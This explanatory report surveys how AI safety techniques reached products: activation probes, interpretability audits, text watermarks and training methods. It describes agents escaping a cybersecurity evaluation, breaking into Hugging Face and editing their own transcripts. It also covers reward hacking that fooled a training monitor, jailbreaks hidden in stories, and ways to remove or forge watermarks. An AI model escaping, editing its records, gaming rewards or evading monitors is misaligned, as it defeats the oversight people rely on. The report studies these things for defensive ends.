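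With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. It can be more accurate than Flash because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. But the exact saving is hard to reconstruct, because Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts passed to Flash as about 8% in one place and 3% in another. Either share would put the cost above one fiftieth if all prompts were the same length.

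The probe alone was slightly worse than Flash, with a weighted error of 2.6% against 2.0%. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the selected probe beats only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the language models, although they claim in places that their probes outperform the language models. Still, the probe's cost is more than 10,000 times lower, which makes a small loss of accuracy easy to accept.

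The researchers also tested deliberate attacks by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to hide each harmful request in a story. It had one attempt per request and no feedback, and a second model confirmed that the resulting answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts and Flash missed 21%. Giving Gemini up to ten rounds of feedback worked no better than repeating the first attempt ten times, so a real attacker would probably do as well by retrying as by refining the prompt.

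### GPT-5.6 and the next model

The Gemini study covered only what users send. OpenAI also runs probes while GPT-5.6 is writing its answer. These probes only pause the answer for a second check, so the user waits only briefly if there is a false alarm. Other probes run alongside the older text classifier that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. If either the probes or the classifier flags a conversation, it goes to the model that can block the answer.

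OpenAI trains and tunes the probes separately for Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models. A probe doesn't carry over from one model to another because the weights **w** in the formula describe a direction in one model's activations, and another model may represent the same idea in a different direction. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes such monitors as "tied to the representation geometry of a specific checkpoint", meaning one saved version of a model. A text filter isn't tied to a checkpoint, because every model it checks reads and writes the same language.

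*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a further use of activation probes, on traffic from OpenAI's own staff. It lists the probes as "Layer 0" of a system that looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than by the user. The layers above are, in order, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and people.

### Is a probe nearly free to run?

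In November 2026, Reflection AI, a company that develops its own language models, published an unusually full account of the problems that keep probes from wide use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Probes used alone are less accurate than language models, they often can't tell which part of a conversation is harmful, and the software that serves models to many users was not built to run probes.

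Their own probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score reflects what came before. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversations with AI agents. Labelling each piece matters because a harmful request may lead to a harmless refusal, and a probe trained on one label per conversation never learns to distinguish the request from the refusal.

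With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same text, detected 72.7%. Part of that gap is probably because the probe was trained on labels from the same source as the test labels, a language model working through a fixed set of policy questions, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt. All three language models in the comparison did better than the probe on an outside set of single requests when false alarms had to be rare. The probe also flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, more than any of the language models, although they judged each session as a whole.

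Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks by Gray Swan's automated attacker. The share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, the probe missed at least one successful attack. The attacker had also never been run against the probe, so it could not adapt its attacks to evade it.

The headline figure is a 0.6% loss of output with 64 people using the model at once. That setup ran the probe on a fifth graphics processor next to the four that ran the model, so output per processor fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the start of an answer rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Many products could accept these slowdowns, but they are far larger than a count of arithmetic operations would suggest. How quickly the answer appears also depends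 on holding back each token until its score arrives and on scheduling the probe's work.

*Undercurrent* (2026), which describes open software for running probes, explains that serving systems process pieces of many users' requests in one pass, so the software has to match each set of activations to the right request. An operator must also decide what happens when a probe doesn't respond in time. Letting the answer through leaves a gap in the protection, but blocking it means a slow probe can take the product down.

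### Looking for concepts and circuits

A probe finds only what someone trained it to find. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to learn what else a network contains. They studied an image classifier neuron by neuron and found neurons that responded to car windows, car bodies and wheels. These fed into a neuron that responded to whole cars, with the windows at the top and the wheels at the bottom. Olah and his colleagues called such a group of connected neurons a *circuit*.

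Many neurons were harder to explain because they responded to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A likely reason is that a network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. The *sparse autoencoder*, which researchers began applying to language models in 2023, tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small network that converts an activation **x** into a much longer list of features **f**, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

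**f** = ReLU(*W***x** + **b**)

**x̂** = *V***f** + **c**

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables of weights *W* and *V* and the constants **b** and **c** to reduce

|**x** − **x̂**|² + λ · the sum of the features

The squared term rewards an accurate copy, and the other term rewards using few features. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can name. Anthropic split the 512 neurons of a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features in October 2023, and by May 2024 it had extracted up to 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet. For a day, it let the public talk to a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, and the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer.

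In March 2025 Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which show how a model's features interact on a single prompt. The researchers replaced some of the model's components with an easier-to-read approximation built from features, then traced which active features influenced which others. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the graph had found a real step in the computation. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

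### A simple probe beats the sparse autoencoder

Also in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results on whether sparse autoencoders would help with a practical job, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team trained some classifiers on autoencoder features and others directly on the model's activations, then tested both on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training.

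The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used only a few autoencoder features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and several members later worked on the Gemini probes.

One task isn't enough to judge whether a tool is useful. This one favoured the probe because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. An autoencoder also leaves out some of the information in the activations, and a classifier may need the missing part. The result explains why probes, the simpler method, reached products first. Exceptions include the Japanese company Rakuten, which in late 2025 adopted classifiers built on autoencoder features to find personal information in messages to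 its AI assistants.

Researchers have since also questioned how much the autoencoder adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons as detectors, without training or labels. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

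### What Anthropic's audits use it for

Before releasing a model, Anthropic looks for bad behaviour that its standard tests might miss. The more ambitious tools suit this work because an auditor often doesn't know what to look for, and can use far more computation on one suspicious answer than a company could on every customer's request. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during training. Some of these features concerned fake or suspicious scenarios, and the researchers suppressed them to see whether the model behaved worse when it was less likely to suspect a test.

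Anthropic used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They started with two copies of the model under study, and trained one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Both copies earn a reward when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but uses a list of features instead of a passage of English.

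During the audit, the model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason. The descriptions helped researchers trace this to badly formed training data, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a later issue of the same digest. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit the flaws of reward models. Agents with the new tool identified the cause without seeing the training data, while agents with sparse autoencoders, or with access only to the model's answers, did not identify it.

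The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and they often include invented details. Themes that recur across many descriptions are more trustworthy than any single claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. The tool also has to write hundreds of tokens to explain one activation, which makes it too expensive for monitoring live traffic.

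Anthropic published the method in May, three months after Opus 4.6 came out. If an audit counts as production use, the method was in production before it was published. That is a generous definition, because an audit affects a product only when its findings can change the model or delay its release.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was aiming for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. As of December 2026, that goal still looks distant. Auditors have used these tools to find real faults in models, but that doesn't show what share of faults they missed. Measuring that share requires models with known faults, and so far researchers have planted most of those faults.

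In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the 91-page report by METR, an outside evaluator, and OpenAI's own 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either. The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote, and they could not question the main model because it was no longer available.

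Someone at OpenAI may still have examined the model's activations, despite the missing words. OpenAI said that its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running, which suggests that this simpler measure would have been enough. However, the agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A monitor that reads activations would not depend on what an agent writes down.

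Companies have started to build such monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they exploit flaws in their tasks, and that probes can detect this signal in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. The work is still closer to Amodei's goal than misuse detection is, because it targets a problem in the model's behaviour rather than in the user's request.

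### How much understanding does safety need?

Amodei argues for deeper understanding because a model that deceives people may also pass every test of its behaviour, and developers would then need to check it from the inside. Probes only partly meet this need, because training one requires examples of the behaviour it should detect. There are plenty of examples of people asking for help with hacking, but few, if any, confirmed cases of a model pursuing a hidden long-term plan. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in December 2025 that the field should keep trying to understand networks fully. Two explanations of a model can fit everything it has done so far but predict different behaviour in future, and knowing the mechanism helps researchers choose between them.

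Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Gemini study, argued against such hopes in May 2025. He said interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, because current methods leave too much of a network unexplained to rule out deception. He favoured using them as one safeguard among several. That December, his DeepMind team called for work on problems where researchers can measure whether a tool helps. The team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks by AI agents.

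The record so far supports Nanda's view of what to build now. Probes became useful within about a year of the companies needing them, while six years of work on circuits has produced aids for expert auditors. But probes could lose their value in the situation that worries Amodei most. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe only against users and leave open whether it would work on a model that tries to evade it. They are also interested in using probe scores as a training signal. This could remove the bad behaviour, but it could also teach the model to represent that behaviour in a way the probe doesn't detect.

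Examining a model's internals can already answer some questions that behavioural tests leave open. *Unlearning* methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, and developers usually judge them by whether the model can still answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after training them to forget knowledge of cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who releases such a model's weights would need to know this, since anyone who downloads them can try to recover the knowledge.

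## Why is watermarking used in some products and not in others?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a language model's choice of words. Researchers at the University of Maryland published a working scheme in January 2023, and Google announced one for its own products in May 2024, an adoption lag of about sixteen months. OpenAI had a prototype by about 2022 but announced no watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, two months after European Union law began to require marking. One reason for the delay was that text watermarks are easy to remove. Another was that OpenAI's own survey suggested it would lose users to rivals that left their text unmarked. No company's text watermark is dependable yet.

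### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe the Maryland scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark changes the pick:

1. The software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random-number generator.
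2. The generator splits the vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The same key and the same previous token always produce the same split.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.
4. It draws up new lists for the next token.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance and only "grey" is green, the chance of "grey" rises to 88%. If the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance of following "Barack", that chance stays above 99% even when "Obama" is red and every other token is green. A simpler version of the scheme banned red tokens outright, so the model could not write "Obama" whenever that token was red.

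The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce. For *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, and a green list that holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary,

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Suppose an essay has 200 words, each of them one token, and half the vocabulary is green at every step. Someone who has never seen the lists should use about 100 green words. If the detector finds 130, *z* is 30/√50, or about 4.2, and the chance of scoring that high by luck is about 1 in 90,000.

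If a school system tested a million student-written essays for a watermark and accused everyone who scored 4.2 or more, it would make about 11 false accusations. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the target at which OpenAI reports its results, it would make 10,000. The share of accusations that are right would also depend on how many students had used the watermarked model.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on a small open model that continued news articles. With δ at 2 and half the vocabulary green, 200-token passages averaged about 160 green tokens. A threshold of *z* = 4 caught 98.4% of the marked passages and flagged none of the human ones, but about 500 passages are far too few to confirm the theoretical false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Most of the misses were passages with predictable wording, such as memorised text or a template full of match times.

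### Random choices that leave the odds alone

The Maryland scheme makes some words likelier than the model intended, which can lower the quality of the text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had proposed a way around this in 2022. His scheme uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token *i* a random-looking number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

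*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave it. For an unlikely token the exponent is large and the result is usually close to zero, so the token rarely wins. Over many contexts each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.

The detector tests a text by adding up −log(1 − *r*) for its tokens. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text averages 1.5 where the model had two equally likely options and 1 where it had only one, so tokens the model had no choice about don't help detect the watermark. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Aaronson as hoping that OpenAI would include the scheme in future GPT releases and warning that someone could defeat it by having another AI paraphrase the text.

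Google's version, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) published the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, five months after *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (Google DeepMind, 2024) announced it for Google's products. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, sometimes including the same token more than once, and scores each one using the key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, and repeats this until one is left, which becomes the next token. More rounds make the watermark stronger.

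For example, a single round might compare two draws, each equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey". If the key scores "grey" higher in this context, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance is 75%. After other words the key will score "overcast" higher, and over a long text neither word gains. The Maryland lists also change from word to word, but their constant boost to green tokens can push up words the model rated as unlikely. SynthID-Text has a second setting that distorts the probabilities to give a stronger signal.

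Watermarking that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged has a smaller drawback. With one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike, so developers have to vary the starting point of the random numbers to limit this.

To test whether users minded watermarking, Google sent part of Gemini's live traffic to a model that watermarked its answers. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates across nearly 20 million responses, with and without the watermark, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, but weaker evidence about specialised work, because Google ran the test itself and published only totals.

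*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested Google's open-source watermarking software on prose and code separately, using two models that anyone can download. In prose, the watermark changed the output no more than a different random seed did. Programmers were among the most vocal objectors to watermarks. In code, one model lost three points of correctness and the other lost nothing measurable, but the detector did little better than guessing.

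### Short texts, rewrites and forgeries

Longer text gives stronger evidence of a watermark, but the evidence grows slowly. If 65% of the words in a text are green, *z* equals 0.3 times the square root of the number of words. A 50-word answer then scores only 2.1, which is too low to accuse anyone, while an 800-word essay scores 8.5. Text with few free choices has a lower share of green words, so it must be longer to reach the same score.

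OpenAI's current watermark, textGrain, combines the Maryland lists with Aaronson's way of preserving the odds, as *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains. It also limits how much of the randomness in the model's word choices the watermark may use, which reduces repetition but weakens the signal. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to company figures reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). It did substantially worse on mathematics.

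The 17% in the headline roughly matches the early theory. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had estimated that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing about a quarter of its tokens. Each changed token can weaken the watermark twice, because it may be on the red list itself and it also alters the lists for the next token. A full translation replaces every word, which removes the original pattern entirely.

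A forger wants to put a watermark on text that the model did not write. One way is to work out the lists by submitting texts to the detector and recording the results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and lists that depend on one previous token, mapping all the lists takes about 2.5 billion tokens of queries. If the lists depend on two previous tokens, it takes 125 trillion, but then every edit damages more of the watermark. A forger can also take a watermarked answer from the model and reverse its meaning by changing a few words, which works better when the watermark is designed to survive light editing.

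People can also accidentally produce a misleading watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who has Claude tidy or translate a press release may cause a human draft to be marked as AI text. Anthropic says that simple proofreading leaves too few of Claude's choices to detect, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. The watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

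People who run a model themselves can avoid all of these schemes. The code that picks the next token adds the watermark, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave that step out. Researchers have tried putting the watermark into the model's weights instead. GaussMark, for example, adds a secret pattern of small random changes to them. Users can't turn that off with a setting, though further training might gradually remove it.

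### One key for a million essays

The 1 in 90,000 in the worked example is an average over all the keys a company might have drawn, but in practice the company draws one key and uses it for everything. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false-positive rate is 1%, but a company that drew a bad key would wrongly flag 10% of human writing. Students who answer the same exam question share a lot of phrases, so a bad key could probably flag many of them at once.

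Dao and colleagues measured the spread across 1,000 keys. OpenAI's detector isn't public, so they rebuilt textGrain from its technical report. The average rate stayed near the advertised 1%, but the rate for some keys was well above that.

SynthID-Text's usual detector has no formula for how often it will flag human text by chance, so an operator runs it on a sample of human text and sets the threshold from the results. This accounts for differences between keys, but it works only while later texts resemble the sample. On Python code, every key Dao and colleagues tried produced false positives at more than the advertised rate. Across text and images, the worst combinations of watermark, key and material had actual false positive rates above 40%. Google has not published the exact settings of its own detector, so these are not measurements of Gemini.

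Schemes that do have a formula can fix this with a stricter threshold. Suppose a company wants to be 99.5% sure that its key wrongly flags no more than 0.5% of human texts. It can do this by flagging only texts whose score would arise by chance less than 0.5% × 0.5% of the time, or 1 in 40,000. If more than 0.5% of keys still flagged more than 0.5% of human texts, the average false-positive rate over all keys would exceed 1 in 40,000, which the formula rules out. The 130 green words in the example would meet this threshold. Dao and colleagues found that most watermarks lose little detection power this way, but they advise against detectors like SynthID-Text's wherever a false accusation would do serious harm.

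### Why OpenAI held its detector back

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing and had not released it. The tool was reportedly 99.9% effective (The Decoder, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector*, 2024). Willison (2024) noted that working prototypes had existed for a couple of years and saw two surveys from April 2023 as the key to the story. In one, people around the world supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such tools to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

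OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark survived local changes, but bad actors could trivially circumvent it by translating the text or rewording it with another model. It might also stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Even a low false-positive rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text. OpenAI had also prioritised images and audio because it considered them riskier at the time.

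Watermarks can be circumvented, but they would still catch the many people who pass off a chatbot's text as their own without bothering to rewrite it. Brookings, an American think tank, takes this view and argues that the realistic goal is to make evasion harder, so that most AI text from popular models stays identifiable. But many of the people who leave the watermark in place will have nothing to hide, such as the second-language writers OpenAI mentioned. Detection is therefore a poor basis for punishing anyone, because it would mostly catch careless and honest users.

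The survey result reflects a coordination problem. Teachers, editors and election officials would get most of the benefit of marked text, while a company that marks its text risks losing customers to one that doesn't. If every company did it, users would have less reason to switch, but no company gains by going first. Google went first anyway, perhaps because it had shown that users couldn't tell marked text from unmarked text, and perhaps because Gemini is a smaller part of its business than ChatGPT is of OpenAI's.

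Watermarks are less useful when each company uses its own than when companies share one. Each company's detector recognises only that company's watermark, so a teacher who wants to rule out the ten most popular chatbots needs ten detectors. If each detector had an independent false-positive rate of 1%, at least one would wrongly flag about one in ten essays written without a chatbot.

### Images and audio went further

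A picture has far more room for a watermark than a piece of text. A square image 1,024 pixels on a side contains about 3.1 million colour values, and software can alter most of them slightly without anyone noticing. A short essay may have only 200 words, many of them dictated by grammar or meaning. Cropping or compressing a picture also leaves much of it in place, whereas paraphrasing an essay can replace nearly every word.

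C2PA, a standard shared by software companies and camera manufacturers, labels a file with a cryptographically signed note of its origin. OpenAI has added these notes to its images since 2024. Nobody can produce a valid signature by accident, so the notes avoid the false positives of a watermark, but a screenshot or a change of format can strip them. No equivalent works as well for text, because people copy the words without the file.

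Watermarks and signed notes therefore complement each other, and companies now use both. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced that its images would also carry Google's watermark, SynthID. It extended this to audio in July. Anyone can check a picture or recording by uploading it to OpenAI's website. At launch, the tool recognised only OpenAI's content, but the company said it wanted to support checks across platforms.

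By the autumn of 2026, rival AI companies shared a signing standard for files and, in some cases, a watermark for images, but nothing comparable for text. Google and Anthropic both use forms of SynthID-Text, but with different keys, and OpenAI uses another method.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to mark output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Timewell, 2026).

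The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The code accepts watermarking as one way to mark content, and its signatories commit to providing detectors. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says providers must also forbid users to remove the watermark. The code asks for several layers of marking because "No single active marking technique suffices", according to a draft quoted by the newsletter writer mvidmar.

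The regulators knew the technology was unfinished. In May, a study for the European Commission (2026) assessed how well methods of marking text identify AI writing, survive editing, resist forgery and work across providers. It called the existing techniques promising but did not find that any met every requirement.

Other governments require less for text. California's AI Transparency Act, which a 2025 amendment postponed to 2 August 2026, requires services with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it leaves out text. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, also cover text. They require visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata, and they encourage but do not require watermarks.

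### How companies have complied

The two companies that began marking text in 2026 took opposite approaches to the coordination problem:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Where chatbot text carries a watermark | Worldwide | European Union only |
| Business customers using the model directly | Always on | Off unless the customer turns it on |
| Who can use the detector | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and schools | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

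In *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Users soon objected. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a tool should not sacrifice any clarity or quality to hide clues in its text. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of cancelled subscriptions. They also describe a watermark-removal program that received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had shown that it worked.

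This was close to the situation in OpenAI's survey question, since ChatGPT's text had no watermark in August. No figures show how many people actually left Claude. OpenAI then chose the narrower rollout, and in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) it described text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. The law has removed most of the competitive disadvantage of marking text in Europe, but the disadvantage remains elsewhere, and OpenAI has so far avoided it.

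Anthropic also watermarks text from older models. Its support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists several released before August, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the page, text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack a reliable watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. This isn't surprising, because the watermark works through those word choices.

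Outsiders can confirm very little of what the companies say about their watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the companies' assurances by what it would take to check them. Outsiders could check that Claude's text contains no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, and both claims held up. Testing the claim about quality would require matched answers from the same model with and without the watermark, which Anthropic has not released. Its assurance that the watermark can't identify users is even harder to check, because a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by finding which key matches, and nothing in the text would reveal this.

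Opening the detectors to everyone would make some of these checks possible, but it would also help people evade detection. Anyone could reword a text until the detector stopped finding the watermark, or collect the detector's answers to work out the lists. OpenAI instead says it restricts access because people might act on missed watermarks and false positives. Regulators and researchers can apply to both companies for access, so independent error rates may follow. For now, the 80% and 95% figures for textGrain are OpenAI's own, and Anthropic has published no comparable figures for Claude.

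## Which techniques were adopted within months, and which were never adopted?

Some safety methods have gone from paper to product within months. Anthropic described constitutional AI in December 2022 and released Claude, a chatbot trained that way, in March 2023. OpenAI was already selling its o1 model when it published the method it had used to teach o1 its safety rules. Other methods have gone years without being adopted. Researchers proposed debate between AI models in 2018, and no major developer has reported using it in a product. The methods adopted quickly mostly changed a training step that companies already ran, and did little harm to the product. The others added work or made the model worse, and nobody required companies to use them.

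### Training a model on written rules

RLHF needs people to compare answers, including answers to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the people who compared answers to harmful requests with a short list of principles in plain English. First, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

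Anthropic wrote that the method "partially replaces" human feedback, because people still judged which answers were helpful. The method let the company change what it was training for by editing the list, without collecting new labels. It also produced an assistant that explained its objections to harmful requests, whereas earlier assistants had tended to give evasive replies. Adoption took three months at most, and Anthropic had been testing Claude privately with business partners before the launch.

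Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, also starts from written rules. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety rules, and the model reasons about the rules before it answers. A second model, which also sees the rules, selects the good examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model as the grader. A preview of o1, which used the technique, had been on sale since September, so the adoption lag is about minus three months. The negative lag mainly reflects when OpenAI chose to publish.

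### Dropping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) came from Stanford University rather than a company that sells a chatbot. It removes the reward model and reinforcement learning from RLHF, leaving one round of ordinary training on people's comparisons of responses.

The derivation starts from the formula for the model that maximises the RLHF reward. Such a model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives

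*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[ π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ] + β log *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt. A comparison between two answers to the same prompt uses only the difference between their rewards, so *Z* cancels. Putting the rest into the loss for training a reward model gives

−log σ( β log[ π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*) ] − β log[ π(*y*₀|*x*) / π₀(*y*₀|*x*) ] )

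where the labeller preferred *y*₁ to *y*₀. The language model's own probabilities now do the work of the score. Suppose training raises the probability of every token in a preferred 200-token answer by 10% and leaves the rejected answer alone. With β at 0.1, the gap between the two rises by about 1.9 points, and the predicted chance that a labeller picks the preferred answer goes from 50% to 87%.

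Mistral used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for the instruction-following version of its Mixtral model in December 2023, just over six months after the paper introducing it, and Meta used it for Llama 3 the following spring. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported results as good as those of existing methods or better, with almost no tuning. DPO also doesn't require training a reward model, a step that can spoil everything after it if done poorly, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO is much simpler to implement and more stable in training.

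DPO reduced the compute needed to train models on human preferences. It did not improve the preference data, and models trained with DPO can still learn to exploit errors in that data.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

The most recent technique to be adopted quickly addresses reward hacking. If a developer trains a model on programs that pass their tests, and some of those programs cheat by hard-coding the expected answers, the model learns both to program and to cheat. Cleaning up the examples can be slow and expensive. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried adding an instruction that asks for the cheating, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", to every training prompt. They left it out when they used the model.

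The method probably works because a model that follows instructions already cheats when told to, so the training gives it little reason to start cheating in general. In four experiments, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skill. One experiment used maths problems in which the user's guess was always correct, which would normally teach a model to agree with wrong guesses too. Instructions that drew more bad behaviour from the model before training generally worked better, so a developer can compare candidate instructions without training a model with each one.

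Wichers and colleagues published their tests of inoculation prompting in October 2025. They had tested it only in supervised training on fixed examples, and found that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful prompts. A developer also has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. By February 2026, under four months later, Anthropic had used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 "in our highest-risk settings", according to its *Sabotage Risk Report* on that model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes the method as a backup to checks on the training tasks and monitoring of the training itself. The method interfered slightly with the monitoring. In a test, the monitor failed to flag one reward hack because an inoculation prompt had described it as permitted.

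Anthropic has not published how much the method contributed to either model, and the evidence from smaller models conflicts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole almost every time during training but almost never after the instruction was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems still cheated in about 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the prompt. It also lost most of the accuracy the training should have added.

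Anyone who types the training instruction can also bring the behaviour back. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) used an improved version of the method to train models on dangerous advice, such as advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the instruction, 12% to 32% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned in the tests that could show an effect. The researchers cut this to 8% or less by replacing the English instruction with an invented token that the company deletes before release. But this version failed on sycophancy and harassment. It also hides the behaviour rather than removing it, and an attacker with access to the weights could recover much of the bad behaviour in two of the three models tested.

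### Four methods with little or no production use

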